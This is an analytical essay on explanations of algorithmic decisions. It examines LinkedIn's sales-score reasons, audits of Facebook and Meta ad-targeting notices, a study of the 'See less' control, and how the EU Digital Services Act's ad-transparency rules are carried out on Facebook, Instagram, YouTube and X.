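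The company then ran randomised tests over three months. Each salesperson received alerts with reasons for some customers, chosen at random, and no alerts for the rest. With job-slot alerts, 17.0% of sales opportunities ended in an upgrade, compared with 14.0% without. Going by the reported p-value of 0.084, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve. Average spending per customer was $65,733 with alerts and $32,626 without. This difference is hard to interpret, because the published standard errors imply that it is far beyond chance, but the published p-value of 0.074 does not. A second test, on recruiting licences, took place during the Covid-19 hiring freezes, and its results were too noisy to show much.

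The main test was of the Account Prioritizer. LinkedIn randomised customers rather than salespeople, because it thought it unfair to give some staff a tool that might raise their pay and withhold it from others. The tool showed scores with written reasons for a random half of each director's customers. It showed no scores for the other half, and the directors relied on their own judgement. The two groups had about 4,500 customers each and were similar in customer size, sales segment and region. The test ran for six months. LinkedIn divided the value of each customer's renewal by its target and averaged the results over customers. This average was 8.08% higher for customers with scores, counting only the directors who opened the tool at least once.

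Every director handled customers of both kinds, so differences in skill between directors can't explain the result. But the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reasons, because no group had scores alone. The 8.08% is the combined effect of the predictions, the reasons and any extra attention a customer received because it had a score. LinkedIn had been giving staff scores without reasons since 2020, so a third group with only scores would have been feasible. Jena and colleagues report that the test shows "the launch of Account Prioritizer with CrystalCandle interpretation" raised revenue. That is accurate for the package, but the figure is not evidence that explanations raise sales.

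The figure may also overstate what LinkedIn gained. A director who spends more time on customers with scores has less for the others. If renewals rose by 4% among customers with scores and fell by 4% among the others, the test would show a gain of about 8%, although LinkedIn had gained nothing overall. The average also gives a small contract the same weight as a large one. The Cyprus Mail reported that LinkedIn had boosted subscription revenue by 8%, which doesn't follow from the test. Jena and colleagues give no margin of error.

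Two later results are larger but less certain. Jena and colleagues compared 280 salespeople who went from occasional to regular use of the scores with 596 who remained occasional users. The regular users did 20.4% better on the same measure. The groups had not differed significantly beforehand, and LinkedIn matched them on region, length of service and several other factors. But a salesperson who became more motivated during the year would probably open the tool more often and sell more.

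Zhao, Jena and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Predictive Optimization and Generation for Business AI*, describe a successor that estimates how much a sales contact would change a customer's spending. They point out that ranking customers by predicted spending can send staff to companies that would have bought more anyway. The reasons shown beside a predicted-spending score explain why a customer is likely to spend more, not why a call would help. The successor used both templates and explanations written by a language model. Zhao and colleagues report a 59.96% gain from comparing staff in North America, who had the system, with staff elsewhere, who did not. The gain is a share of the change in the comparison group, so if the bookings ratio had risen by 5 points elsewhere, a 60% gain would mean that it rose by 8 points in North America.

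### Knowledge about customers or trust in the score

The reasons may have worked because they gave staff useful facts about their customers. In an example from the Cyprus Mail, the customer had grown by 240 workers over the past year and job candidates had become 146% more responsive in the last month. A salesperson can mention either fact on the phone. One salesperson told LinkedIn that most of the accounts were already on their radar, "but perhaps not for the reasons highlighted". Others said the reasons saved them from gathering the same figures from several reports. A LinkedIn vice-president said that staff now used the reasons to direct customers to training and support.

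These benefits do not depend much on whether the reasons are faithful. The fact that a customer's paid job posts rose from 10 to 15 is worth knowing even if it had little effect on the score. The attribution then only picks a few facts out of a hundred, and a simple rule such as "show the three biggest changes" might work as well. LinkedIn could test this by showing two groups of sales staff the same scores, with facts chosen by attribution for one group and by the rule for the other.

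Faithfulness matters more if staff use the reasons to decide when the score is wrong. Suppose a director sees that a customer's workforce has grown by 240, but knows that the growth came from a merger and that the customer plans to cut its recruiting budget afterward. She can discount the score. Finding a fault in a prediction this way would show the kind of understanding the focus group asked for. But it works only if workforce growth actually raised the score. If a threshold or a low weight has hidden the main reason, she may check a fact that hardly mattered and conclude that the score is sound.

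On the other reading, the reasons mainly made staff more willing to use the scores. LinkedIn treats trust and adoption as goals, and reports that 85% of the sales staff had looked at the scores at least once. In a later survey covering about 142 accounts, 86% of responses were positive. Zhao and colleagues also report that the signals salespeople considered most important matched the model's top features, "reinforcing trust in the recommendation logic". As with the managers in Passi and Jackson's fieldwork, a match with intuition reassures staff but doesn't help them spot a wrong score.

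Greater trust in a score can raise sales even if directors don't understand it. If the score is right 80% of the time and a director's own guesses are right a hypothetical 65% of the time, a director who always follows the score will do better than one who ignores it. If written reasons improved understanding, directors who saw them would overrule more of the wrong scores than directors who didn't, without also overruling more of the right ones. None of LinkedIn's published evaluations measures this.

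Experiments elsewhere have measured how explanations affect people's use of AI predictions and answers, and most of the results are discouraging. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and some also saw a written explanation. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not meaningfully change their accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. It was 48.8% after they also saw an explanation, though they had become more confident. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding text to visual explanations raised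 trust and people's sense that they understood the AI, but both were self-reported.

However, some evidence suggests that written reasons can teach people something about a model, at least when the text stays close to the attributions. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Martens and others in which people who read stories based on SHAP values understood a model's reasoning much better, by an objective measure, than people who saw the raw values. The stories did not change how often people's decisions agreed with the AI's.

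None of these experiments used salespeople. Someone judging a stranger's income from a table of facts has little to check an explanation against, whereas a director may have known a customer for years. This is the best argument that LinkedIn's staff could use the reasons well. However, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a similar objection in *The Lancet Digital Health* about medicine, where the users are also experts. *Explaining explainable AI* (Wright, 2022) quotes them as calling it a "false hope" that people can judge an AI decision by reading an explanation of that one decision. Mistakes do much less harm in sales, where the worst result of a misleading reason is usually a wasted call or a lost contract, and LinkedIn can measure whether the tool pays for itself without knowing why it does.

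## Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" tested with bought advertisements

When Facebook users ask why an ad appeared, they have much less information to check the answer against than LinkedIn's directors, who could compare a written reason with what they knew about a customer. The users don't know what audience the advertiser requested or which other ads competed for the same space. In 2018, researchers published a way around the first problem. They bought ads, targeted them at volunteers, and compared the notices the volunteers saw with the audience they had requested from Facebook.

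Facebook's *Making Ads Better and Giving People More Control Over the Ads* (2014) announced a tool, available from every ad, that explained why someone was seeing the ad and let them add or remove the interests Facebook used to choose their ads. A person shopping for a television, for example, might later see ads for speakers or a games console because Facebook thought she was interested in electronics. According to The Star's *Facebook offers users control on ads viewed* (2014), users in the United States would get the tool within weeks and those elsewhere in the following months. In 2016 Facebook added a list of interests and behaviours linked to the user, and in 2018 it added details of who had paid for the ad, according to *Exploring Facebook's "Why Am I Seeing This Ad" Feature* (Angus, Burgess and colleagues, 2023).

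### Ads with a known audience

*Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) divides ad delivery on Facebook into three processes. Facebook infers attributes about each user, such as an interest in electronic music. The advertiser then chooses an audience by attribute, and Facebook runs an auction to match ads with users. The "Why am I seeing this ad?" notice mostly described the advertiser's choice. It typically began with "one reason" for the ad, for example that the computer maker Acer wanted to reach people interested in electronic music. In 76% of cases it added that there "may be other reasons", followed by an age range, a gender and a place.

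The researchers wrote a browser extension that recorded the ads and notices people saw while using Facebook. They collected 26,173 different ads from 35 volunteers, mainly colleagues and relatives. But only the advertisers knew what audiences they had requested, so the researchers could not use these records to check whether the notices were accurate.

The researchers therefore ran 135 ad campaigns recommending holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice. They gave each ad a unique text so that they could match it to its notice. Facebook campaigns with an audience of fewer than 20 people often failed, so the researchers uploaded the volunteers' contact details along with thousands of phone numbers or names from public voter records, then narrowed the audience with attributes they knew the volunteers had. They also bid €25 per thousand views, although Facebook suggested €7 to €8. Of the 135 campaigns,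 96 reached at least one volunteer, and the researchers collected 254 notices from 14 people.

They judged the notices on five properties:

| Property | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The notice lists all the advertiser's criteria that the user meets | In 79 campaigns with two or three criteria, volunteers only ever saw one |
| Correctness | The advertiser really used everything listed | In 65 campaigns with no location set, every notice suggested one |
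| Personalisation | Users see the criteria that apply to them | Yes, in both campaigns that tested it |
| Consistency | Users who meet the same criteria see the same notice | No violations in 65 campaigns |
| Determinism | One user always sees the same notice for the same targeting | Notices varied for 3% of the 12,144 ads that someone saw more than once |

The researchers had targeted the ads using only contact lists and attributes, but Facebook told the volunteers that the advertiser might want to reach adults living near them. Facebook had apparently added each user's current location. Andreou and colleagues call such a notice misleading rather than incorrect, because the word "may" keeps it from being false, and they do not think Facebook intended to mislead. But users can't contest the notice, because they can't show that a "may" is wrong.

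Fourteen volunteers were enough for most of the findings, because a single notice that omits a known criterion proves that notices can be incomplete. The sample is weaker evidence of which criterion Facebook will show, and the researchers are more cautious about that.

### Hiding a sensitive criterion behind a popular one

When a campaign combined two attributes of the same kind, the volunteers' notices showed the more common one in all 52 cases, across 23 campaigns. For example, an ad for people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) produced a notice about video games. When the attributes were of different kinds, Facebook seemed to choose which one to show by a fixed order of priority. Demographic attributes such as education came first, then interests, then the advertiser having the person's contact details, and last behaviours such as a type of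 purchase.

In The Conversation, a member of the team describes an ad that the researchers aimed at a list of email addresses, with interests in photography and Facebook as added criteria. The notice told recipients only that they were interested in Facebook, an interest they shared with 1.3 billion other people. The email list accounted for nearly all of the narrowing, but the notice omitted it. LinkedIn's software at least ranked its sentences by attribution, whereas Facebook's rule tended to pick the criterion that narrowed the audience least.

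An advertiser could exploit this while losing few of the people it wants to reach. According to The Conversation, typing "alcoholic" into Facebook's targeting tool would bring up suggestions that included people interested in Alcoholics Anonymous. If Facebook listed 10,000 such people in a city, and 9,500 of them were also interested in Facebook, an advertiser who required both interests would lose 500 people. If the rule holds, the other 9,500 would read that the advertiser wants people interested in Facebook. The notice would be true, and the control it offers would work, since a user who deleted her interest in Facebook would fall outside the audience. But the advertiser could drop that criterion from the next ad and reach her again.

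The Conversation also suggests that an advertiser could hide that an ad targets people with incomes below $20,000 by adding an interest in Facebook to the targeting. The researchers' results make this less certain, because Facebook classed some financial attributes, such as net worth, as demographic, and demographic attributes took precedence over interests. However, attributes of this kind came from data brokers, which compile records about people from sources such as public registers and loyalty cards. When an advertiser used a broker's attribute, the notice named the broker but not the attribute, so the income targeting might be hidden even without the added interest.

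In three campaigns the researchers excluded people who had a certain attribute, and the notices did not mention the exclusion either. The omission matters for discrimination because the journalism organisation ProPublica had shown in 2016 that advertisers could exclude people by race from housing ads. Excluded people never saw the ad or its notice, and those who did see the notice would not learn from it that anyone had been left out.

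Users could also look up their attributes on a separate Ad Preferences page, but this too was incomplete. About 45% of the attributes that American advertisers could choose came from data brokers, and none of these appeared on any volunteer's page. A Facebook representative told ProPublica that this was deliberate, because Facebook had not collected the data itself. The page did give a reason for each interest, usually that the user had liked a page or clicked on an ad related to the topic. But 97% of these reasons did not identify the page or ad, so a user who wanted to get rid of an interest could not tell what had caused it.

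Facebook revised the notice in July 2019. In *Understand Why You're Seeing Certain Ads*, Thulasi (2019) wrote for the company that it had previously highlighted "one or two of the most relevant reasons", and that users would now see more detailed targeting, including the interests or categories that matched them with the ad, and clearer information about where these came from. The first statement fits poorly with the experiments, in which Facebook had picked the most common attribute rather than the most relevant one. The change seems to have been real. In the notices that Angus and colleagues collected up to early 2023, many interests appeared together on the same ad, so Facebook had dropped the limit of one attribute. Someone would have to buy ads again to find out whether a notice now lists every criterion.

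### An ad aimed at every adult

Even a complete list of the advertiser's criteria would describe only the targeting. Facebook's models select which of the targeted users see the ad, so an ad with very broad targeting can still reach a narrow group.

Suppose a courier firm advertises for drivers on Facebook, targets the ad to anyone aged 18 or over in the United States, and bids $10 per application. The model predicts that 2% of men and 0.5% of women who see the ad will apply. In the simple auction from the start of this topic, the ad is worth 20 cents on a man's screen and 5 cents on a woman's. If a shoe ad worth 10 cents is competing for the same space, men see the job ad and women see the shoe ad. This can happen even if gender isn't an input to the model, because people's past clicks can indicate gender.

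A man who opens the notice reads that the firm wants to reach adults in the United States. By the standards of Andreou and colleagues, this notice is complete and correct, and every man who opened it would see the same one. But it explains almost nothing about why he saw the ad and his sister did not. Because she never saw the ad, she gets no notice that might prompt her to ask.

Buying ads would not reveal the problem if researchers compared the notice only with their own settings. The 2018 campaigns also limited the influence of Facebook's choices as much as possible. The researchers told Facebook to reach as many people as it could, instead of those most likely to click, and their high bids helped them win auctions. Andreou and colleagues explicitly left the question of how ads are matched to users for later work, since the matching depends on every competing advertiser as well as on Facebook's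 algorithm.

Researchers can measure delivery with a different kind of experiment, in which they give an ad a broad audience and count who receives it. Several audits of this type have found that Facebook's algorithms distribute job, housing and education ads unequally between groups. No individual notice could show this pattern, which spans thousands of users. But a particular user still doesn't learn from these audits which of her past actions led the model to pick her.

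### What Meta shows users and what it sells to advertisers

In *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, Burgess, Carah and colleagues (2024) compared the notices with the products Meta sells to advertisers. An advertiser can define a "core" audience by age, gender, place and interests. It can create a "custom" audience by uploading a list of customers or choosing people who have visited its website. It can also ask for a "lookalike" audience of people who resemble its existing customers. In all three cases, Meta's system learns from each showing who responds to the ad and adjusts who sees it next.

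Two of the researchers each recorded the first ten ads they saw each day on each of Facebook's website, its app and Instagram, for three days in January 2023. Of these 180 ads, 74% came with only a core explanation, and most of those gave just basic facts such as age and location. One ad was for a performing arts centre in Brisbane, which, according to the notice, wanted to reach people aged 18 and over in Australia. Burgess and colleagues found it implausible that the ad was going to adults all over the country. Either the centre had used narrower criteria that the notice left out, or it had asked for all adults and Meta's model had found the likely ticket buyers. A user can't tell which happened.

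The same pattern appeared in a much larger collection from the Australian Ad Observatory, which had gathered 789,557 ad sightings from 1,817 volunteers through a browser plugin by February 2023. In 40% of them, the notice listed only age, gender and location, and in another 27% it added interests. Lookalike explanations appeared in about 1%, but Burgess and colleagues argue that all ads now follow the lookalike logic, because the model keeps searching for people similar to those who have already responded.

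Andreou and colleagues knew the true targeting but had notices from only 14 people. The Observatory had hundreds of thousands of notices but did not know the true targeting, so it cannot show that the 40% were incomplete. Burgess and colleagues themselves think that many advertisers may now give Meta only generic criteria because this gets the best results. If so, the notices are accurate about the advertiser's criteria but omit the part of the process that matters most. Brown, Carah and colleagues, in *No targets, just vibes*, suggest calling such advertising "tuned" instead of targeted.

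Notices that name interests can also mislead readers about who chose them. ADM+S, the Australian research centre that runs the Observatory, gives the example of a suitcase ad whose notice lists "travel", "London" and "working professional". Readers might assume that the advertiser picked those labels. Burgess and colleagues could not work out whether Meta lists only the advertiser's selections or also interests that proved useful in its own model. If a label stands in for a sensitive trait, the answer determines whether the advertiser or Meta is responsible.

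Users who doubt a notice have no way to check it. One of the researchers saw an ad for children's shoes with a notice that they had interacted with the brand's Facebook or Instagram page. They were certain they had not. But they had bought the shoes in a department store, where they gave a partner's phone number at the till, and had sent a photo of the shoes through Messenger, another Meta service. The ad might have resulted from any of these actions or from none of them.

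### Meta adds the models to the notice

In a 2022 submission to an Australian government inquiry, Meta called the tool a "clear explanation" of what influences the ads people see. In February 2023, it revised the notice to cover part of the process that researchers had found missing. Pavón (2023), in *Increasing Our Ads Transparency*, wrote that privacy experts and policy specialists had consistently asked for more openness about how machine-learning models contribute to ads. Besides the advertiser's choices, users would now see topics summarising how their activity on and off Meta's services "may inform" the models. His examples of such activity include liking a post on a friend's page and using a sports website. Meta introduced the new notice on Facebook first, then extended it to Instagram's main feed in October 2023, its Stories in May 2024 and its Reels in April 2025.

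Cai, Shenoy and Gupta (2023), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Personalized Advertising*, describe why Meta's engineers found this difficult to build. The models use extremely complex features and connect people's activity with ads in unintuitive ways. The ad system also combines several models through a complex formula, so explaining one of them would not explain the result. The notice has to appear within one or two seconds, while the user is looking at the ad, which leaves little time for the repeated scoring that Shapley methods need.

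The revision is an improvement, because users can now learn that the platform's models played a part and what sort of information they use. But "may inform" has the same weakness as the "may" of 2018. The courier firm's notice could now list cars and football among a man's topics, and he still would not know whether either affected his predicted 2%, or that the prediction for women was lower. Pavón's announcement reports no test of whether the topics are faithful.

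### Asking for fewer ads on a topic

Meta also lets users choose "See less" for a topic, and promises to show them fewer ads about it and to stop advertisers from targeting them by an interest in it. When Meta introduced this control in 2021, it was built around such interests. Meta then removed thousands of targeting categories between 2022 and 2024, partly because of civil-rights settlements and political pressure. It also introduced Advantage+ audience, which uses AI to find an audience without detailed criteria from the advertiser.

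Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, tested whether the "See less" control still worked. In early 2024 they recruited 201 Facebook users through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. They assigned the topic of parenting to 110 parents living with a child under ten, and body weight control to 91 people who had dieted and exercised. These topics can be painful, for instance for people who have lost a pregnancy or had an eating disorder. Participants shared eight ads from their feeds in the first round and seven in each of two later rounds, with about a week between rounds. At the start of the second round, the researchers asked a randomly chosen half to mark "See less" for their topic, and 74 people did so.

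They then scored every ad as related to the topic (1), somewhat related (0.5) or unrelated (0). The table shows the average score as a percentage.

| Round | Parenting, no change | Parenting, "See less" | Body weight, no change | Body weight, "See less" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 13.0 | 16.3 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Straight after | 12.3 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| A week later | 19.1 | 13.9 | 16.1 | 11.4 |

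A week after the change, people who had marked "See less" were seeing 27% fewer parenting ads and 29% fewer body-weight ads than the others, a difference of only about a third of an ad per person out of seven. Neither difference was statistically significant, even at the lenient 10% level, and Castleman and Korolova conclude that the control is ineffective. The figures support a more cautious conclusion, because the study was too small to tell a modest effect from chance. They do make it unlikely that the control removes nearly all ads on a topic. Meta did warn users that they might still see some related ads.

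Body-weight ads increased in both groups because Castleman and Korolova had asked participants to visit the websites of advertisers such as WeightWatchers and Noom. Most participants had seen no such ads in the first round, and the visits were meant to imitate people who keep browsing a subject. This made the test harder for the "See less" control, whose promise about targeting covers interests but not website visits. A person who asks to see less about dieting and then looks up a diet plan may have stopped targeting based on her interests but allowed targeting based on her visit, and she would not learn this from the words "See less".

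The control also seemed to work less well for some of the people most likely to need it. Among participants who marked parenting, the share of related ads rose slightly for women aged 25 to 45, from 15.5% to 18.3%, but fell from 18.7% to 4.1% for everyone else. After correction for four tests, this difference was significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.085), and there was no such difference for body weight. The parenting result would be expected if Meta's models rely on age and gender, or on behaviour that goes with them, but the groups were too small to establish that.

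Castleman and Korolova also classified the notices, counting one as generic if it listed only age, gender, language and a broad location such as the United States. Of the ads for local businesses and services, 67% had a generic notice, 17% had one that mentioned an interest, and 16% had one that mentioned an activity such as visiting a website. Most of the 222 ads on participants' topics in the last round also had generic notices, including those that people received after asking to see less. The "See less" group had more notices based on activity, which fits the idea that some ads reached people because of their website visits.

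Castleman and Korolova describe the generic notices for local ads as unfaithful, since a notice about adults in the United States does not account for an ad from a nearby clinic. But if the clinic left the choice of audience to Advantage+, the notice may accurately reflect a request that specified almost nothing. Castleman and Korolova could not tell which ads had used Advantage+, because the notice does not include that information. Their categories also cover the advertiser's criteria but not the activity topics that Meta added in 2023, which might have given some participants a better clue.

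The distinction makes little difference to someone trying to change what she sees. A woman who has asked to see fewer parenting ads and still gets ads for nappies opens the notice and reads that she is an adult in the United States. She can't change either fact, and the notice doesn't direct her to a control for whatever led the model to show her the ad. EU rules now call for explanations that cover the platform's reasoning as well as the advertiser's audience.

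## Ad explanations on YouTube, Instagram, Facebook and X under EU law

The EU's rules on ad explanations are part of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. The DSA has applied to platforms in general since February 2024. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal paper on its advertising rules, notes that it took effect earlier for the very largest platforms. Before the DSA applied to them, companies such as Meta could decide what their ad notices contained.

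### What the law requires

Article 26 covers the notices. The Council of the EU's text of the law requires a platform to give each person, for each ad, meaningful information about "the main parameters used to determine the recipient" and about how to change them where possible. The information must be easy to reach from the ad. The article also bans ads that rely on profiling with sensitive personal data.

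In the courier firm example, a model's predictions determined which adults saw the job ad. On a natural reading, Article 26 therefore covers delivery as well as targeting. But the article doesn't define "main" or set a level of detail, so platforms have a lot of room to choose what to disclose.

Article 27 requires platforms to set out in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, such as the one that orders a feed. They must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. This is a global explanation, the same for every user, whereas Article 26 calls for a local one about a single ad. The law firm Freshfields notes in *DSA decoded 10* that Article 27 does not apply to search engines or require platforms to disclose every parameter. If a platform offers several ways to order a feed, users must be able to switch between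 them from the feed. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with more than 45 million users in the EU, to offer at least one option that does not use profiling.

Article 39 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to keep a public, searchable repository of their ads, with each ad remaining there for a year after it last appeared. An entry must include the advertiser, the dates, the number of people reached and, if the ad targeted particular groups, the main parameters used to include or exclude them. Facebook's notices in the 2018 experiment never mentioned exclusions.

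This list refers to the groups an ad was meant for, which suggests targeting rather than delivery. According to a recital, repositories should cover both "targeting criteria and delivery criteria". But recitals, the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, help courts interpret the law without creating duties of their own, so a platform could argue that the article requires it to disclose only the advertiser's targeting.

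### Notices collected in Germany

*A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) examines how Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X carry out these duties. The data came from volunteers in Germany who installed Who Targets Me, a browser extension that records the ads they see and the accompanying notices. The researchers analysed 48,511 notices, but 38,011 came from Facebook, some dating back to 2017. Their comparison of the four platforms used 3,500 notices from each, 500 a month from September 2024 to March 2025.

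They derived four criteria from the law. A notice should be precise, giving values ("aged 18–24") as well as categories ("your age"). It should show whether the advertiser or the platform chose each criterion. It should identify the source of the data, such as the user's profile, activity on the platform, tracking elsewhere or a customer list from the advertiser. It should also be accurate, listing all the factors that materially affected who saw the ad and no others.

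Benzaamia and colleagues tested the first three criteria by searching the notices for characteristic wording, such as "the advertiser chose". They counted individual phrases, and one notice can contain several.

| Platform | Precise phrases | Who chose the criterion, going by the wording | Phrases that identify a data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 99.6% | Advertiser 56%, platform 33% | 72% |
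| Facebook | 98.58% | Advertiser, wherever the researchers could classify it | 84.3% of the half they could match to a source |
| X | 76.8% | Advertiser 88.6%, platform 0% | About 15% |
| YouTube | 1.1% | Nobody 84%, Google 11% | About 15% |

Benzaamia and colleagues consider Instagram's notices the best of the four. They have separate panels for the advertiser's choices and the user's activity, and most of the sources they list are activity on Meta's own services. X's notices were usually specific about age, place and interests, but vague about customer lists and people who resemble an advertiser's followers. None of them mentioned X's own algorithms, and some said only that the reason for the ad was not available. On all four platforms, few phrases mentioned tracking on other websites, although the companies do a great deal of it.

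The researchers think these gaps may breach Article 26 and call the result a "formal form of compliance". But the article is loosely worded, and no court has yet ruled on how precise a notice must be. The Facebook figures are less direct than the others because the researchers reconstructed the phrases from data that the extension captured when Facebook sent it to the browser, and they could not match every field to a phrase.

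### Precise wording and faithful wording

The precision figures measure how the notices are worded. Phrases about demographics such as age and gender, or about place and time, made up 89% of the Facebook sample and 65% of the Instagram sample. Nearly all of these phrases gave a value, so they counted as precise. The 98.58% figure therefore mostly reflects that Facebook writes "aged 18 or over" instead of "your age".

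A notice for the courier firm's ad would therefore do well in the table, because "Aged 18 or over" and "living in Germany" are precise and the firm chose them. But the notice would leave out the prediction that determined who saw the ad.

A vague notice can describe how an ad was targeted more faithfully than a precise one. When an advertiser asks for people who resemble its customers, Meta's notice tells users that the advertiser supplied a group of customers and that Meta's technology used it to find similar people. Benzaamia and colleagues class this notice as broad because it does not identify the customers or explain what made the user similar to them, but it describes how Meta selected the audience more accurately than an age range does.

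Precise explanations are still useful because readers can sometimes tell when they are wrong. A woman of 50 who reads that an advertiser wants people aged 25 to 40 knows that something is wrong and can complain. She couldn't catch that error if the notice gave only "your age" as a reason.

### What Google tells YouTube viewers

Google's notices on YouTube are mostly of this kind. Benzaamia and colleagues collected reasons that include "your gender", "parental status", "websites that you've visited", the video the person is watching and "Google's estimation of your interests". About 69% of the phrases concerned time or place, often only the time of day and the person's general location. One notice could contain several near-identical phrases about estimated interests, and the researchers wondered how Google generates them.

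Users can also look at My Ad Center, a Google page that shows the interest categories, such as travel, that the company has inferred about them. However, earlier studies cited by Benzaamia and colleagues found that such pages at Google and Facebook were typically vague about where the categories came from. A user would probably not find out which search or video led Google to infer an interest in travel.

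To test the accuracy of YouTube's notices, the researchers used four new profiles with no viewing history. The first was not signed in, and the second was signed in with ad personalisation off. The third had personalisation on but YouTube search history off, and the fourth had both on. Each profile made the same searches, such as "rent a car" or "online banking", and the researchers recorded the ads and notices that followed.

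Across 60 searches, 11 ads appeared for all four profiles, with the same advertiser, campaign and web address for each profile. The notices for the profile with both settings on consistently listed search terms as a reason, while those for the other three listed only the time of day and general location. Benzaamia and colleagues infer that YouTube used the search terms for every profile but disclosed this selectively.

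This inference holds only if the search is also the reason the ads reached the other three profiles. The researchers could not observe that, because they hadn't bought the ads and didn't know the advertisers' settings. A car-hire firm, for example, might target both people who search for car hire and anyone in Berlin in the evening. YouTube could then match the fourth profile by its search and the others by place and time, and all four notices would be accurate. The matching campaign and web address don't rule this out, since one campaign can combine several kinds of targeting. The researchers also kept only ads that reached all four profiles, which makes this explanation more likely because broadly targeted ads are the most likely to do that.

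However, the profiles were blank, so YouTube had little information beyond the search and the location. Switching off search history stops YouTube from saving a search, but YouTube still has to read it to return results. If car-hire ads appeared on all four profiles straight after a search for car hire, the search would be the most likely cause on each. Benzaamia and colleagues chose search terms for the test partly because such ads appear reliably across profiles.

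They could have settled the question by repeating the test at the same time of day with unrelated searches. If the 11 ads had then disappeared from all four profiles, that would have shown that the search terms mattered for all of them. They could also have bought an ad aimed only at one search term, so that they knew the true reason it was shown. Their account of the experiment includes neither check. They cite a 2023 study by Medjkoune and others, which found that YouTube's notices did not disclose when an advertiser had chosen the specific videos on which its ad would appear. Together, these results make it likely that YouTube's notices leave out important reasons, although the search experiment alone does not prove it.

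If the researchers are right, Google explains its ads least fully to the people who share the least data with it. A user who has turned off her search history would read that she saw an ad because of the time and her location, and might reasonably conclude that her search had nothing to do with it.

### A campaign with one criterion

Benzaamia and colleagues tested Google's public ad repository, the Transparency Center, by running a YouTube campaign for users in France. They chose only the location, which Google requires, and left age, gender, interests, keywords and everything else unrestricted. They also switched on the settings that let Google's system find a suitable audience. The repository then presented geographical location, demographic information and contextual signals as criteria the advertiser had chosen.

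The researchers had placed the ad themselves, so they knew they had not selected the other two. Why these appeared is less clear. Google's system may have used demographic and contextual data to decide who saw the ad, in which case the repository attributed the platform's decisions to the advertiser. Google might reply that the advertiser had asked it to make those decisions by switching on the automatic settings. Or the system may not have used the data at all, and the repository may list such categories whenever a campaign has a setting for them, even if the setting is "everyone".

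The researchers' other data fit a blanket label, at least for contextual signals. They matched 189 of the YouTube ads they collected to repository entries. All 189 entries listed contextual signals, but none of the notices users saw for those ads did. Either Google's system uses context for every ad, or the repository fills in the label automatically. In both cases, readers learn nothing from the label about a particular campaign. Running the French campaign again with the automatic settings off would help show which explanation is right.

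The confusion could harm an advertiser. An auditor who suspects a firm of keeping a job ad away from women might find "demographic information" among its choices in the repository and take this as evidence against the firm, even if it chose only France. If Google's model caused the imbalance, she would be investigating the wrong company.

Benzaamia and colleagues also compared the repositories with the notices for the same ads. Google's repository lacked 46.5% of the criteria in users' notices, and X's lacked 28.9%. Google's figure is high partly because 131 of the 205 missing items were references to the time of day, for which its repository has no field. Without these, the share falls to about 24%. But the remaining omissions include every reference to people who resemble an advertiser's customers, and 33 of the 79 references to interests.

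X's repository contains many detailed terms but does not label them by type, so "computer games" might be an interest, a topic or a keyword. In one case, a user read that an advertiser wanted people interested in data centres, while the repository listed terms such as laptops and desktops. The researchers had to guess each term's type using their own rules, and some of the missing criteria on X may be terms these rules misclassified.

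Meta's repository gives only age, gender and location. These matched the notices, except where the repository gave a more exact location. The researchers could not find 48% of the Facebook ads and 9% of the Instagram ads they looked up, although the ads were recent enough for the law to require an entry.

### Facebook's notices from 2017 to 2025

Benzaamia and colleagues use the older Facebook notices to compare three periods. From 2017 to 2019, the notices mostly gave the advertiser's criteria with their values, for example people aged 25 to 40 living in Berlin. About 60% identified data from the user's profile as the source, and 30% identified activity on Facebook, such as liking a page.

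From 2019 to 2022, Facebook added more reasons to its notices about why a user was shown an ad, including watching a video, using an app, or having a particular employer or level of education. The notices became more detailed but harder to interpret. For example, the wording "based on activity such as liking pages or clicking on ads" did not make clear whether the advertiser had asked for such people or Facebook's system had selected them.

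Meta displayed the activity topics it added in 2023 separately from the advertiser's choices, which made it much easier to see what Meta and the advertiser were each responsible for. But according to Benzaamia and colleagues, the notices became less detailed, because Meta removed explicit values such as a person's employer or education and stopped saying where the data came from.

The evidence for the loss of detail is weaker than the evidence for the clearer split. The published precision percentages combine all the years, so they can't show a decline. The paper's list of data fields has employer and education continuing until 2025, which is hard to reconcile with their removal in 2023. Website changes also interrupted the collection several times, so a field missing from the records may still have been in use.

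It is also uncertain how much of the change the DSA caused. Meta attributed the new notice to requests from outside experts, but announced it shortly before EU regulators began supervising the largest platforms. The EU had adopted the law in 2022, so Meta already knew what it would require.

A less detailed notice can be just as faithful. If an advertiser in 2018 targeted employees of a certain company, a notice that identified the company gave a precise and relevant reason. An advertiser who now leaves the choice of audience to Meta's models has specified no employer to report, and a topic such as travel may be the closest a short phrase can get to the reason.

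### Who could check a notice

Outsiders can find out what an advertiser requested by placing ads themselves, as the researchers behind the 2018 experiment did, but platforms control who can advertise. Benzaamia and colleagues tried to repeat their French campaign on X, but X spent several months verifying their advertiser account and had not approved it by the end of the study.

Even outsiders who buy ads learn only about targeting. To check the reasons for delivery, they would need the kind of override that LinkedIn's engineers can run on their own feed. Outsiders can only create new profiles, as in the YouTube experiment, and can't hold the competing ads constant.

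The same company writes both the repository entry and the notice, so the repositories don't solve the problem. If the two disagree, at least one is incomplete or wrong, but even when they agree, as Meta's do on age and gender, both may just repeat the advertiser's settings. Comparing them is also slow, because no platform gives an ad an identifier that appears in both. Benzaamia and colleagues could link only about 5% of their YouTube notices to a single repository entry.

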